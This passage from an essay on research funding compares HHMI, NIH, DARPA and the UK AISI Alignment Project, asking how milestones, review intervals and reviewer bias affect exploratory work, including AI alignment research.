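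Azoulay and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. Before the appointments, the two groups had worked on about equally novel topics and been cited by a similarly broad range of journals, so HHMI had not obviously picked people who were already exploring. Similar senior scientists judge both HHMI appointments and early-career prizes, so they are unlikely to be much better at spotting explorers in one role than in the other. Scientists also could not apply to HHMI themselves in those years, because universities nominated them. Nintil replies that a university that knows what HHMI likes will nominate that sort of person. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out the possibility that judges recognised scientists "destined to push the scientific frontier outward".

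A government that wanted to copy HHMI would also need to know which of its terms mattered. The study cannot separate the effects of the long appointment, the lenient first review and the freedom to change topics from one another, or from the effects of money and prestige. HHMI now spends roughly $1 million a year on each investigator. Its laboratories trained about five times as many future prize winners as the comparison group's, so part of the effect may come from ambitious young researchers who wanted to work in an HHMI laboratory.

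Grant length may have mattered less than the other terms. Azoulay and colleagues describe a typical NIH project grant as lasting three years, but Nintil found that fewer than 10 percent of such grants were that short, even in 2011. They usually last about five years, as long as an HHMI appointment did in the 1990s. Renewal rates differ much more. HHMI renews more than 80 percent of its investigators, who end up with a median of 16 years of support, whereas an NIH grantee's chance of renewal starts at around 30 percent. If these figures also hold for the 1990s, HHMI investigators mostly gained confidence that a review would not end their work, rather than a longer wait before it. That would fit Manso's reasoning, but confirming it would require a randomized trial in which a funder extended some scientists' grants, made renewal more lenient for others, and left a third group on ordinary terms.

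Even a trial like that would not show that reviews are bad policy. In a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), which Nintil discusses, a funder seeking breakthroughs does best by starting many projects and quickly ending those that show little promise, which is nearly the opposite of HHMI's approach. The model treats the supply of projects as fixed, but scientists choose what to propose partly based on how long a funder will wait, so a funder known for early cancellation may never see the proposals that need ten years. Early cancellation therefore makes most sense where a cheap early test exists, as it does for some interpretability methods but not others.

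### The NIH's own version

The NIH has run a programme like HHMI's since 2004, so a state agency can offer these terms. Its Director's Pioneer Award gives a scientist about $700,000 a year for five years, based on a career record and a short research plan. Nintil reviews an evaluation of the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006. The evaluation had better comparison groups than the HHMI study, including finalists who narrowly missed the award, scientists with matching records on ordinary NIH grants, HHMI investigators, and a random selection of NIH grantees. The evaluators counted citations and asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

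Taking all the measures together, Nintil judges that Pioneers did about as well as HHMI investigators and better than the finalists, who in turn did better than the matched grantees. Even the weaker Pioneers compared well in the experts' ratings for impact, since the bottom quarter of their range began around where the top quarter of the matched group's did. Selection is still a problem because the finalists started with slightly weaker records than the winners.

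For the same total cost, however, a random set of ordinary NIH grants would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more total citations. The Pioneers' most-cited papers did better than those of the random grantees, but the evaluation gives no per-dollar figure for such papers. An official who wants the most output for the money would therefore choose ordinary grants. One who values a few exceptional results more than all the others together could reasonably prefer the Pioneer Award, but would have to defend that choice with far fewer papers.

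Of the 21 Pioneers who told evaluators what had become of their plans, seven had changed direction and six thought their project had failed. Under a fixed list of deliverables, many of these would have counted as breaches of contract. But among applicants who did not receive the award, 80 percent still pursued at least part of their idea, using other grants or working without funding, and 24 percent pursued all of it. Ordinary funding rules slowed these scientists down but did not stop most of them. They could probably find other money more easily than most researchers, though, and a young researcher with one grant has less freedom to pursue an idea that was turned down.

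### What early citations miss

Short-interval reviews of scientific work often rely on publication and citation counts. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tested whether such counts are biased against novel research. They followed 661,643 papers from 2001, across all scientific fields, for 15 years.

They measured novelty by looking at the journals in a paper's reference list. If two journals had never appeared together in any earlier reference list since 1980, the pair counted as new. A new pair earned more credit if the journals belonged to distant fields, which Wang and colleagues judged by how often papers had cited each of them alongside other journals. Suppose there are three other journals. Papers have cited the first journal of the pair alongside them 3, 0 and 5 times, and the second journal 6, 2 and 3 times. The similarity of the pair is

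(3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3) / (√(3² + 0² + 5²) × √(6² + 2² + 3²)) = 33 / 40.8 = 0.81

The pair scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, because the two journals already had much the same neighbours. A pair with no neighbours in common would score 1. A paper's novelty is the sum of the scores of all its new pairs.

One high-scoring paper came from the group of Peter Klein, then an HHMI investigator. It showed how valproic acid, an old drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on an enzyme that helps switch genes off. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, including one that linked a gene expression journal with a psychiatry journal. Its score of 6.89 put it among the most novel 1 percent of papers in its field, and the paper led other researchers to study the drug as a cancer treatment.

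Only 11 percent of papers contained any new pair. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1 percent of its field, and compared such papers with similar ones that had no new pairs. Over 15 years, the highly novel papers had 57 percent higher odds of being among the 1 percent most cited. If an ordinary paper has a 1 percent chance of becoming a hit, that raises the chance to about 1.6 percent, so most highly novel papers still did not become hits. They also had 15 percent higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth rather than in the middle, which made novel research riskier as well as more rewarding.

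In roughly the first two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be top-cited, but from the fourth year they were more likely. Moderately novel papers, which had some new pairs but scored below the top 1 percent, took at least nine years to overtake ordinary ones. A funding review that judged a laboratory after three years by its citations so far would therefore penalise it for the papers most likely to be top-cited later.

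Much of the eventual success of highly novel papers came from citations in other fields. These papers had 95 percent higher odds of being top-cited outside their own field, but no clear advantage within it, and were at a disadvantage there in their first seven years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016), which summarizes an earlier version of the analysis, reports an 18 percent gap in Impact Factor (a journal's average citations per recent paper).

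Journal pairs are only a rough measure of new ideas. Wang and colleagues point out that a breakthrough can also come from a new instrument or an unexpected observation, neither of which necessarily changes a paper's reference list. They also counted a new pair only if a later paper used it again within three years. That rule removes accidental pairings, but it may also remove novel ideas that nobody took up, which would make novelty look more successful than it is. The exact delays may not apply to AI, where researchers often publish online first and cite one another within weeks. A novel paper may need less time to be noticed there, but a three-year review might also come too late to be useful in such a fast field.

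In the 1990s, Australia based part of its university funding on the number of publications each university produced. Linda Butler of the Australian National University reported in 2003 that academics responded by publishing many more papers, especially in journals that were rarely cited. In 2017, Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues reexamined the case using data from a longer period and concluded that the impact of Australian research had risen. Their dispute is about average quality, not exploration. A researcher could respond to the formula by splitting one cautious study into three papers or by abandoning a risky idea, but only the second response would reduce exploration.

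### How reviewers treat novel proposals

A funder could avoid these problems by ignoring metrics and asking experts, as the National Academies recommended, but experts can also reject good ideas without relying on metrics, as Capecchi's reviewers did with his best one. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues redesigned a real grant competition at an American medical school to examine how reviewers treat ideas like his.

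Entrants in the competition submitted 150 short proposals for new research on hormone-related disease, each by a single author. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, for 2,130 evaluations. Authors and reviewers did not know one another's names, and reviewers did not know who else was reviewing.

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The difference was up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is large given that scores typically varied by 1.7 points after accounting for differences between proposals and between reviewers. Proposals were randomly assigned to reviewers, so closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults. If so, the fear that specialists in a small field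 will favour their own approach may be exaggerated. However, the competition hid applicants' names. In interpretability, reviewers could often guess who wrote a proposal from its methods, so friendship or rivalry might matter more.

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its pairs of medical keywords that had never appeared together in earlier papers. A little novelty raised reviewers' scores, but a lot lowered them by an amount comparable to the effect of expertise.

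This second result is less certain because novelty, unlike the assignment of reviewers, cannot be randomized. Boudreau and colleagues tried to adjust for other differences but could not rule out that highly novel proposals were worse on average. The later success of novel papers in the study by Wang and colleagues does not settle the question, because those papers had already passed editors and reviewers. They may have done well because reviewers were right to be strict and had blocked the weaker novel ideas.

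If reviewers do undervalue novelty, hiring more of them will not help. Averaging their scores removes random disagreement, but if everyone marks a novel proposal one point too low, the average will also be one point too low. To correct for bad metrics, Wang and colleagues recommend using several indicators and counting citations over more than the usual two or three years, but neither change would have persuaded Capecchi's reviewers. An agency that replaces its numerical targets with expert panels may therefore remove the metrics' bias against exploration but keep the reviewers' bias.

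Both biases apply to exploratory research whatever its purpose. An unusual idea for training more capable models would face the same slow citations and sceptical reviewers as an unusual idea in alignment. The biases disadvantage safety research more than capability research only if a larger share of safety research is exploratory, or if capability researchers can more easily persuade reviewers with an early benchmark score.

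### Two recent critiques

In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), Heimo Müller argues that all of this has become worse in Europe. Müller works at the Medical University of Graz in Austria and has spent almost four decades applying for grants, coordinating projects and reviewing applications. He says funders have to decide before the knowledge exists, so they reward what applicants can describe convincingly in advance. A scientist who admits that the outcome is unknown loses points for feasibility. Successful applications become templates, and each reform that adds more detailed criteria gives applicants more to optimise. He calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

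His point about large research consortia is the most concrete. Among N partners there are

N × (N − 1) / 2

possible pairs, so 10 partners have 45 relationships to maintain and 30 partners have 435. Müller thinks that direct collaboration becomes very difficult somewhere between 20 and 35 partners. The project must still deliver proof that its parts fit together, so the partners write reports that describe a unity they do not have. The arithmetic is sound, but he presents the thresholds as a hypothesis, and members of a well-designed project don't all need to talk to one another.

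Müller draws on experience rather than new data, and some of his evidence is thin. He cites consultants who advertise a 65 percent success rate in one European competition, about three times the average, as a sign that polished writing counts for more than good research. But consultants can choose promising clients and have reason to advertise their best figures. He also worries that conflict-of-interest rules push panels towards reviewers from distant fields, who judge an application by its form. Boudreau and colleagues' experiment suggests that distant reviewers would be more generous, though perhaps less accurate. Müller acknowledges that the system still sometimes funds important exploratory work. His account is credible evidence that applicants feel pressure to promise results, but it cannot establish how much that pressure has changed research.

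The Wolfram Institute's *How Democratic Coarse-Graining Filters Against Some of the Research That Matters Most* uses 64 sources to trace a 75-year history of five technologies: mRNA vaccines, genetic testing, large language models, personal computers and smartphones, and the World Wide Web. Periods when the research was uncertain and far from results were about three times as likely to be underfunded as other periods. The article borrows the idea of coarse-graining from physics, where scientists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of following every molecule. It argues that legislators can support only research whose value is still clear in a similar summary.

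The article's main example is the biochemist Katalin Karikó, who failed to win grants for mRNA research for more than a decade and whose university demoted her four times. She later received a Nobel Prize for work that made the COVID-19 vaccines possible. The article suggests that with earlier public funding, such vaccines might have been nearly ready when the pandemic began.

All five technologies succeeded, however, which makes the count hard to interpret. If funders turned down 100 long and uncertain lines of research, of which 5 would have led to something important and 95 would have led nowhere, a historian who studied only the 5 would find that the funders were wrong every time. The figure of three times also rests on one person's judgment, made with hindsight, of which periods were uncertain and which were underfunded, and the article does not give the rules for those judgments. Its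 author favours online organisations that fund science and can easily rewrite their own rules, but the five histories do not test whether such organisations choose better.

The article's most prominent exception is DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. According to the article, DARPA can back long, risky projects because its defence mission protects it from the scrutiny that civilian agencies face. But DARPA has still had to answer to Congress and its own directors, who have at times asked its computing researchers for results on a schedule.

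## What happened when DARPA tied computing research to milestones?

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. In the 2000s, a staff of little more than a hundred people spent about $3 billion a year on contracts with companies and universities. Its programme managers, scientists and engineers who leave other jobs to work there for a few years, hold much of the power. One programme manager can choose the projects, set their targets and stop the ones that disappoint, whereas the National Science Foundation has panels of experts review each proposal. Other governments have copied this arrangement, and Britain partly modelled its agency ARIA on DARPA.

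*DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, by Cheney and Van Atta, describes how a programme usually begins. The manager asks the armed services what they need and asks researchers what might soon be possible. DARPA may then pay for small trial projects, called seedlings. If these go well, the manager proposes a larger set of projects, with ambitious technical goals that can be met within a fixed budget and schedule. The heads of the office and the agency must approve the proposal. The manager should also be able to answer a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. One is what "mid-term and final 'exams'" will show whether the work has succeeded.

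Jack Ruina, DARPA's director from 1961, cared more about scientific merit than immediate military use, and funded research with money that did not expire at the end of the year. Erica Fuchs describes in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* how this changed during the Vietnam War. In 1970 Congress briefly barred military funding for research without a direct or apparent military purpose, and Heilmeier later insisted on deliverables and milestones in every DARPA order. The agency has moved back and forth between the two approaches ever since.

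### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion attempt to build machines that could see, reason and understand speech. *Strategic Computing* (2002), by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes how two of the programme's founders disagreed about how to run it. Robert Kahn, who headed the computing office, wanted to fund the underlying technology and let applications follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted applications that Congress and the armed services could picture. In the final plan, DARPA promised a driverless scout vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy, each with dated goals.

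The Army's vehicle had to pass a series of demonstrations. In 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre at roughly walking pace, and it later drove faster and farther. But shadows and changes in light easily confused its vision system. According to Roland and Shiman, the contractor, Martin Marietta, concentrated on passing the next demonstration and had little time to try the methods that university researchers were developing for the vehicle. DARPA gave up on the vehicle in the late 1980s, when it was still far from able to scout a battlefield. The Navy used parts of the planning system developed for it, but the pilot's assistant never entered service.

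Some of the underlying research did better. By 1988 Sphinx, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, could recognise continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The university also used Strategic Computing money to start its own line of driverless vans, and kept improving them for years.

None of this amounted to machine intelligence, and DARPA turned increasingly to high-performance computing, where machines can easily be compared by speed. The shift looks like legibility bias, but Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987 and cut its AI funding, also had a scientific objection. He thought much of the AI of the time was clever programming without general principles, and its rule-based expert systems did later fall out of favour. Nobody can say what the same researchers would have achieved with the same money and no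 deadlines, so the history is better evidence of how demonstrations distract contractors than of how much research they prevent.

### Reviews under Tony Tether

Tony Tether, an electrical engineer who had worked for military contractors and the Pentagon, became DARPA's director in June 2001. In *Dr. Tony Tether*, DARPA's transcript of two interviews with him, he recalls that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked him to restore the DARPA of twenty years earlier, whose director was always "on the verge of being fired". Rumsfeld apparently wanted more risk. Tether thought the staff did good work but lacked excitement. He took control of the money away from the agency's office heads, and some of them left.

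A few weeks after Tether arrived, the vice president asked for a briefing. Tether told the office heads to replace the words on their slides with pictures. The briefing lasted five or six hours, and he believes it "armor-proofed" the agency against the Pentagon's bureaucracy. DARPA does have unusual protection from scrutiny, as the Wolfram Institute's article argued, but in this case Tether won it by making the research easy for senior politicians to understand.

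Under Tether, researchers had less protection, and their funding came to depend on go/no-go reviews of results promised in advance. Critics put the interval between reviews at 12 to 18 months, while Fuchs gives six to nine months as typical. As a hypothetical example, suppose a four-year project has an 80 percent chance of passing each review. With yearly reviews, it faces three, and its chance of passing them all is 0.8³, or 51 percent. With reviews every six months, it faces seven, and the chance falls to 0.8⁷, or 21 percent. A good reviewer would mostly stop bad projects, but a project that needs two years to produce its first result must pass several reviews before then.

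In May 2005 Congress held a hearing on the subject. Its record, the House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), includes figures that DARPA had compiled for the Senate:

| | FY2001 | FY2004 |
|---|---|---|
| All DARPA computer science | $546 million | $583 million |
| Part awarded to universities | $214 million | $123 million |
| Universities' share | 39% | 21% |

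The record also reprints a *Science* editorial by Edward Lazowska of the University of Washington and David Patterson of the University of California, Berkeley. They argued that DARPA had built much of modern computing by betting on people with vision and good reputations. It had paid for the basic protocol of the internet in 1973, twenty years before most people had any use for it. They wrote that short review intervals, secrecy and restrictions on foreign researchers were now driving universities away. Both men worked in the field that had lost funding, but a Pentagon advisory board had expressed similar concerns.

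Tether denied that DARPA had decided to move away from universities or long-term research. He told the committee that the agency funds problems rather than disciplines, and that computer scientists now shared its money with researchers from other fields on the same teams. DARPA's budget for basic research in all fields had more than tripled, from $54.9 million in 1999 to $169.9 million in 2005. It was also funding software that would learn its user's habits, which was a long-term goal. He complained that his critics never named the research that was not being done. He took them to be saying that their good work in the past entitled them to the same funding in the future. In his testimony, he discussed research topics and total funding, but not the time between reviews.

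William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, answered that such losses are "might have beens", which become visible only years later. In written replies after the hearing, he named four neglected areas, including a new approach to computer security and a better understanding of parallel computing. But when the committee asked whether software that learns was the kind of long-range research DARPA should fund, he said he didn't know enough about the programme to answer.

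The growth in basic research spending is weaker evidence than it looks. Universities received nearly four times as much from DARPA's budgets for applied research and technology development as from its basic research budget. Much of the open-ended computing research whose loss critics regretted had been labeled "applied", so it could shrink while official spending on basic research tripled.

### Where the university money went

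DARPA gave the Senate its own explanation of the fall. Four areas account for the losses it itemised:

| Area | FY2001 | FY2004 | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million | The programme moved from research to building a supercomputer |
| Intelligent software | About $28 million | About $8 million | The tools matured and went into military command systems |
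| Cybersecurity | $20 million | $4 million | More of the work became classified |
| Asymmetric threats | $11–12 million | None | Congress ended the programme |

These losses add up to about $100 million. The total fall was $91 million, so universities must have gained about $10 million elsewhere.

The programme that Congress ended was part of Total Information Awareness, which searched large collections of data for signs of terrorism. Legislators stopped it over privacy concerns, and no change in DARPA's reviews would have saved it. DARPA also had security reasons for keeping some research secret. Tether told the committee that his researchers had built a more dangerous version of Slammer, a program that had spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and had then stopped it on a test network. Publishing the defence would have helped attackers design around it. Universities generally do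 not do classified work, so they lost this research regardless of how long it was likely to take.

Together, the cybersecurity and asymmetric threats items account for a little over a quarter of the listed losses. The effect of secrecy was probably larger, because DARPA's spending on computer science outside universities rose from $332 million to $460 million, and an unstated part of that increase went to classified programmes.

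Almost three quarters of the listed losses came from the other two areas, where money followed the work from research into products. This is what DARPA is supposed to do with a successful idea. It hurts exploration only if the agency starts too few new uncertain projects to replace the old ones. In 2003 Tether had told the same committee that DARPA was "more idea limited right now than we are funding limited". This surprised many computer scientists, who had ideas but could not get money for them.

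The figures also exclude universities' work under company contracts. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reports that direct awards to universities fell by 41 percent between 2002 and 2004, from $207 million to $123 million. Including subcontracts and classified work, university funding fell by 25 percent, from $215 million to $161 million. Some of the apparent loss was therefore a shift from direct awards to subcontracts. But Stephen Keckler, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told the magazine that universities do more confined and less creative work as subcontractors.

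The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq are another possible cause. A scientist who directed a large military research programme told IEEE Spectrum that generals were pressing Tether for things they could use immediately. An urgent need is a reason to want results early, which is different from preferring results that are easy to count. Robert Kahn, who had favoured underlying technology over applications in 1983, defended Tether's changes on these grounds, telling the New York Times, "People think it should stay the same, but times have changed."

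Projects that ended because of the reviews alone are hard to find. Leonard Kleinrock, one of the researchers behind the internet's predecessor, turned down DARPA money because the agency insisted he employ only American graduate students. Patterson wanted to use machine learning to make large computer systems more reliable. DARPA rejected his proposal after months of silence, but so did the National Science Foundation, which relies on peer review. Google, Microsoft and Sun then each agreed to give his laboratory $500,000 a year for five years. The laboratory planned to review its own progress after three years, and Patterson expected the sponsors to leave it alone otherwise.

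Keckler and Doug Burger had a new processor design and needed several million dollars to build it. The National Science Foundation did not have that much money, but DARPA did. Keckler found it a struggle to renew the grant every two years, but the project still went from a proof of concept to a prototype and was supporting 30 researchers by late 2005.

The hearing therefore establishes that universities lost a large amount of money while DARPA's total spending on computing rose. It is much weaker evidence that go/no-go reviews caused the loss. Its figures also sort money by recipient, which doesn't show how much went to exploratory research, because universities and companies can both do either routine or exploratory work.

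### What programme managers did

Fuchs studied what programme managers did with researchers in four semiconductor technologies. One DARPA office had supported all four, two in the 1990s and two under Tether. She drew on more than 50 interviews, mostly with DARPA managers, professors and people in industry.

A DARPA manager from the 1990s told her how he came to fund silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles, showed him a graph with two points, which suggested that a key electrical property depended on how much germanium the material contained. The manager told him, "Two dots don't make a program," and asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and received a small grant. The manager then phoned a scientist at IBM, found that he had noticed the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million. DARPA required the researchers it funded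 to present their results to one another at workshops, so leading scientists who would normally have guarded their findings began to share them.

The third point on the graph was a milestone, and the decision that followed was a kind of go/no-go review. But the manager knew enough physics to tell which result would be informative. He could choose the test after seeing the first data, and Woo could provide the answer in a day. The same manager also paid IBM and Lincoln Laboratory to develop competing versions of another technology so that he did not have to guess which would work, and both did.

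Under Tether, managers more often brought established companies together with universities and start-ups. They held invitation-only workshops where competitors shared knowledge, and helped companies agree on how the parts of a larger system should develop. Many of DARPA's calls for proposals barred universities and small start-ups from leading a project, which would have reduced direct university funding even without milestones. Fuchs concludes that managers kept their methods but used them at a later stage of development. She therefore doubts that DARPA was "dead", as some academics feared.

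Her account suggests that DARPA under Tether was doing a different job from the old agency, rather than doing the same job badly. If so, whether exploration suffered depends on who took over the old job. Tether looked to the National Science Foundation for new ideas, but in 2004 the foundation's computing directorate could fund only 16 percent of competitive proposals, the lowest rate in the foundation. Wulf, who once ran that directorate, told the committee that researchers respond to such odds by proposing safer projects.

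Fuchs's study cannot show which style produced better technology, because the two technologies from the 1990s had already reached production lines when she wrote, while the two from Tether's period were still in development. Her evidence also comes from an office that worked on chips, where a manager can ask for a third point on a graph. A manager funding research to understand deception in AI models may not know what to measure.

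### When milestones helped

The best case for a strict target is DARPA's stealth aircraft program. In 1974 the agency began looking for an aircraft that radar could barely detect. It wanted to reduce the aircraft's radar signature by at least a factor of ten, but most companies offered only slight improvements on their existing designs. By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. DARPA had not invited Lockheed at first, and the company had asked to take part without pay. Heilmeier, the director who brought exams to DARPA, approved that request. Lockheed's small test aircraft flew successfully in 1977, and the Air Force received its first stealth fighter in 1981.

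In this case a numerical target led to new methods, because the known ones could not reach it. A target of 10 percent improvement would probably have rewarded companies that made small changes. The measure was also closer to the desired outcome than many AI benchmarks are, since a plane that returns a weaker radar signal is harder to shoot down. Cheney and Van Atta warn that their cases are not a random sample, and that DARPA, like most organisations, publicises its successes more than its failures.

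Tether himself used a target that left researchers almost complete freedom. In 2005 DARPA offered $2 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cover more than 100 miles in under ten hours, and 195 teams applied. The agency specified the result and did not review the teams' plans for achieving it. Stanford University won, and even Patterson called the race a "milestone in machine learning". The race achieved more than the staged demonstrations of the 1980s, although computers had also improved enormously. However, a prize leaves the losers to pay for their own exploration, and it requires a goal clear enough for everyone to see whether a team has met it.

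The US government created ARPA-E to apply DARPA's methods to energy. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied the agency's internal records on many projects in *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020). They found that managers revised projects as results came in, including their milestones and budgets, and ended some that were doing badly. A missed milestone could therefore lead to either a new plan or a cancellation.

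In Manso's terms, a manager who rewrites the milestone instead of cancelling the project lets a researcher return to the known method after a failure. Goldstein and Kearney's study shows that a public agency can manage research this way, but not that ARPA-E produced more breakthroughs than it would have with fixed plans or no milestones. Energy research also has convenient measures, such as the cost of storing a unit of electricity.

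Flexible milestones also have drawbacks. A manager who can change a target can do so to protect a favourite project, and an auditor will find it hard to tell this from a change based on what the research has found. Programme managers who stay for only a few years may prefer work that produces results before they leave. Wulf thought that new officials' desire to make their mark also led agencies to change priorities too often, and that the best researchers would avoid a field unless they expected support to last for decades.

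These cases suggest that the number of milestones matters less than who judges them and when they are set. Under Tether, researchers sometimes proposed their own milestones, but had to do so before the work began. The manager who asked for a third point did so only after seeing the first two. A DARPA seedling could have paid for the unplanned first weeks of Lu and Lindsey's project on the character that chatbots adopt, and a manager who understood the field could then have set a reasonable milestone. Without the seedling, the group would have had to commit to a result before it knew what question it was studying.

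## What kinds of safety research do governments fund?

By 2025, a group with a half-formed question about AI behaviour could apply for government money. That July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on controlling AI systems and making them act as people intend. The fund started with £15 million, a large sum for the field, and grew to £27 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

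UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them, fewer than one in 13 of all applicants. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects.

Some of the money was private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. A government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, names Microsoft, Anthropic, several charities and an Australian government department among the other backers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI wanted independent teams to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" and said its money would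 not influence the selection. But each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. The awards therefore reflect the choices of a government-led coalition, which may differ from those a ministry would make alone.

### What applicants had to promise

UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria:

| Criterion | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims |
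| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, with a realistic budget and schedule |
| Innovation | An original approach that goes beyond incremental improvement |
| Actionability | Clear, tangible outputs and a route to practical use |
| Capacity | A team with the skills and record to deliver, and a reasonable budget |

An application had to pass all five criteria, so an original idea could not make up for a vague outcome. Lu and Lindsey's project on the character that chatbots adopt would probably have done well on relevance and innovation, but the group would have struggled at the start to describe the project's expected outcomes.

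The fund defined outputs loosely, so its criteria are less strict than they sound. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, lists papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes as acceptable outputs. A team whose idea failed could presumably deliver a paper explaining why. The institute also told applicants it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, or between immediate and long-term benefits.

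The timetable may have mattered as much as the criteria. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to announce its shortlist a week later, which meant reviewing 800 applications at a rate of 160 per working day. The review may have taken longer than planned. This stage eliminated about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants. A reviewer in a hurry can quickly see that a proposal has a clear objective and a list of outputs, whereas an open question takes more thought to assess. If the process was biased towards legible proposals, the bias probably entered at this stage. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so they could not tell whether a reviewer had found their idea wrong or just vague.

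Each shortlisted applicant worked for three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped refine the proposal. About 59 percent of shortlisted applicants then won a grant. A good sponsor could help a team explain an open question without inventing results for it, but a cautious sponsor could persuade the team to propose a safer project. Sponsors did not sit on the final panel, so they could not vote for proposals they had helped write.

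### Payment by milestone

Grant holders receive funding monthly in arrears, after submitting milestone-based reports. At the end, the institute checks a final report against the outcomes both sides agreed at the start. If a team cannot finish, a formal review may end the funding or demand part of it back, unless the team has valid reasons. The institute says reporting will be proportionate to a project's size and length, and will typically include a monthly call with the sponsor and some agreed metrics.

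On paper, this is closer to the DARPA of the 2000s than to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. In practice, much depends on what the sponsor accepts as a milestone. The published terms allow "Detect deception with 90 percent accuracy by March," which would discourage exploration. They also allow "Report on three approaches by March, including those that failed," which would not, and a monthly report of that kind could give the researcher useful feedback.

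The grants are also short. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. Manso's model of exploration shows how much this range matters. Suppose one attempt takes three months and the known method succeeds half the time. A six-month grant allows two attempts, so a new method is worth trying only if its chance of working is above one in three. A 24-month grant allows eight attempts, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. The fund would pay for doctoral students but not for a whole four-year doctorate, so a student who wanted to spend that long on one uncertain question needed other support.

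The original notice on the government's grants website, also titled *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people who were just starting to explore the field. Later answers to applicants added that approval was less likely for anyone who could not show they had delivered such work before. Both statements are reasonable, but together they favour established researchers from other fields over complete beginners.

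### Sorting the projects

The institute described three of the 60 projects in its announcement, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. One way to sort them is to call a project well specified if someone outside the team could say, before the work began, what result would count as success, and exploratory if not.

| Project | Aim | Class |
|---|---|---|
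| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Explain in general terms how training can produce a dangerously misaligned AI | Exploratory |
| Mechanism and information design | Use the economics of rules and incentives to design institutions around AI systems | Exploratory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Find out what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Unclear |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that judges how reliable information is and reasons in a way people can inspect | Unclear |
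| Precision optimisation | Test whether a new training algorithm makes the results of training more predictable | Well specified |

The rule does not settle the two unclear cases. The preferences project has a definite question, but nobody can say what an answer would look like. LawZero, the non-profit behind Scientist AI, has described the parts it will build. An official could check that those parts exist, but would still have to decide how much safer they must make the system for the project to count as a success.

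Two to four of the five projects are exploratory, depending on how one classifies these two. The five are not a random sample, since the institute picked three of them to illustrate the fund's range. Even if they were, the result would be compatible, at the 95 percent level, with anything from 4 to 59 exploratory projects among the 60. But the five projects do show that a government-led fund with milestones and a demand for tangible outputs can pay for open-ended theory.

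The well-specified project raises a different problem, because a manager who looked only at the numbers could mistake faster training for safety progress. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Most optimisers produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. The project will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance. Those results would be the easiest to report, and they would also help capability researchers.

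The fund's agenda is further evidence that it wanted theory. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers subjects from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and UK AISI said in a forum post that it had deliberately chosen areas that AI safety researchers underrate. In statements that UK AISI published, two of its advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised the search for provable guarantees. A proof is unusual in that another specialist can check it with great confidence, although nobody can promise to find it by a given date. Officials who like definite results may therefore be more willing to fund mathematics than open-ended interpretability research, even if both are equally uncertain at the start.

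### The missing second round

When ministers announced the grants in February 2026, they said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change. It also described the £27 million as already awarded, whereas the February announcement had called it the total available, so a second round may have needed new money.

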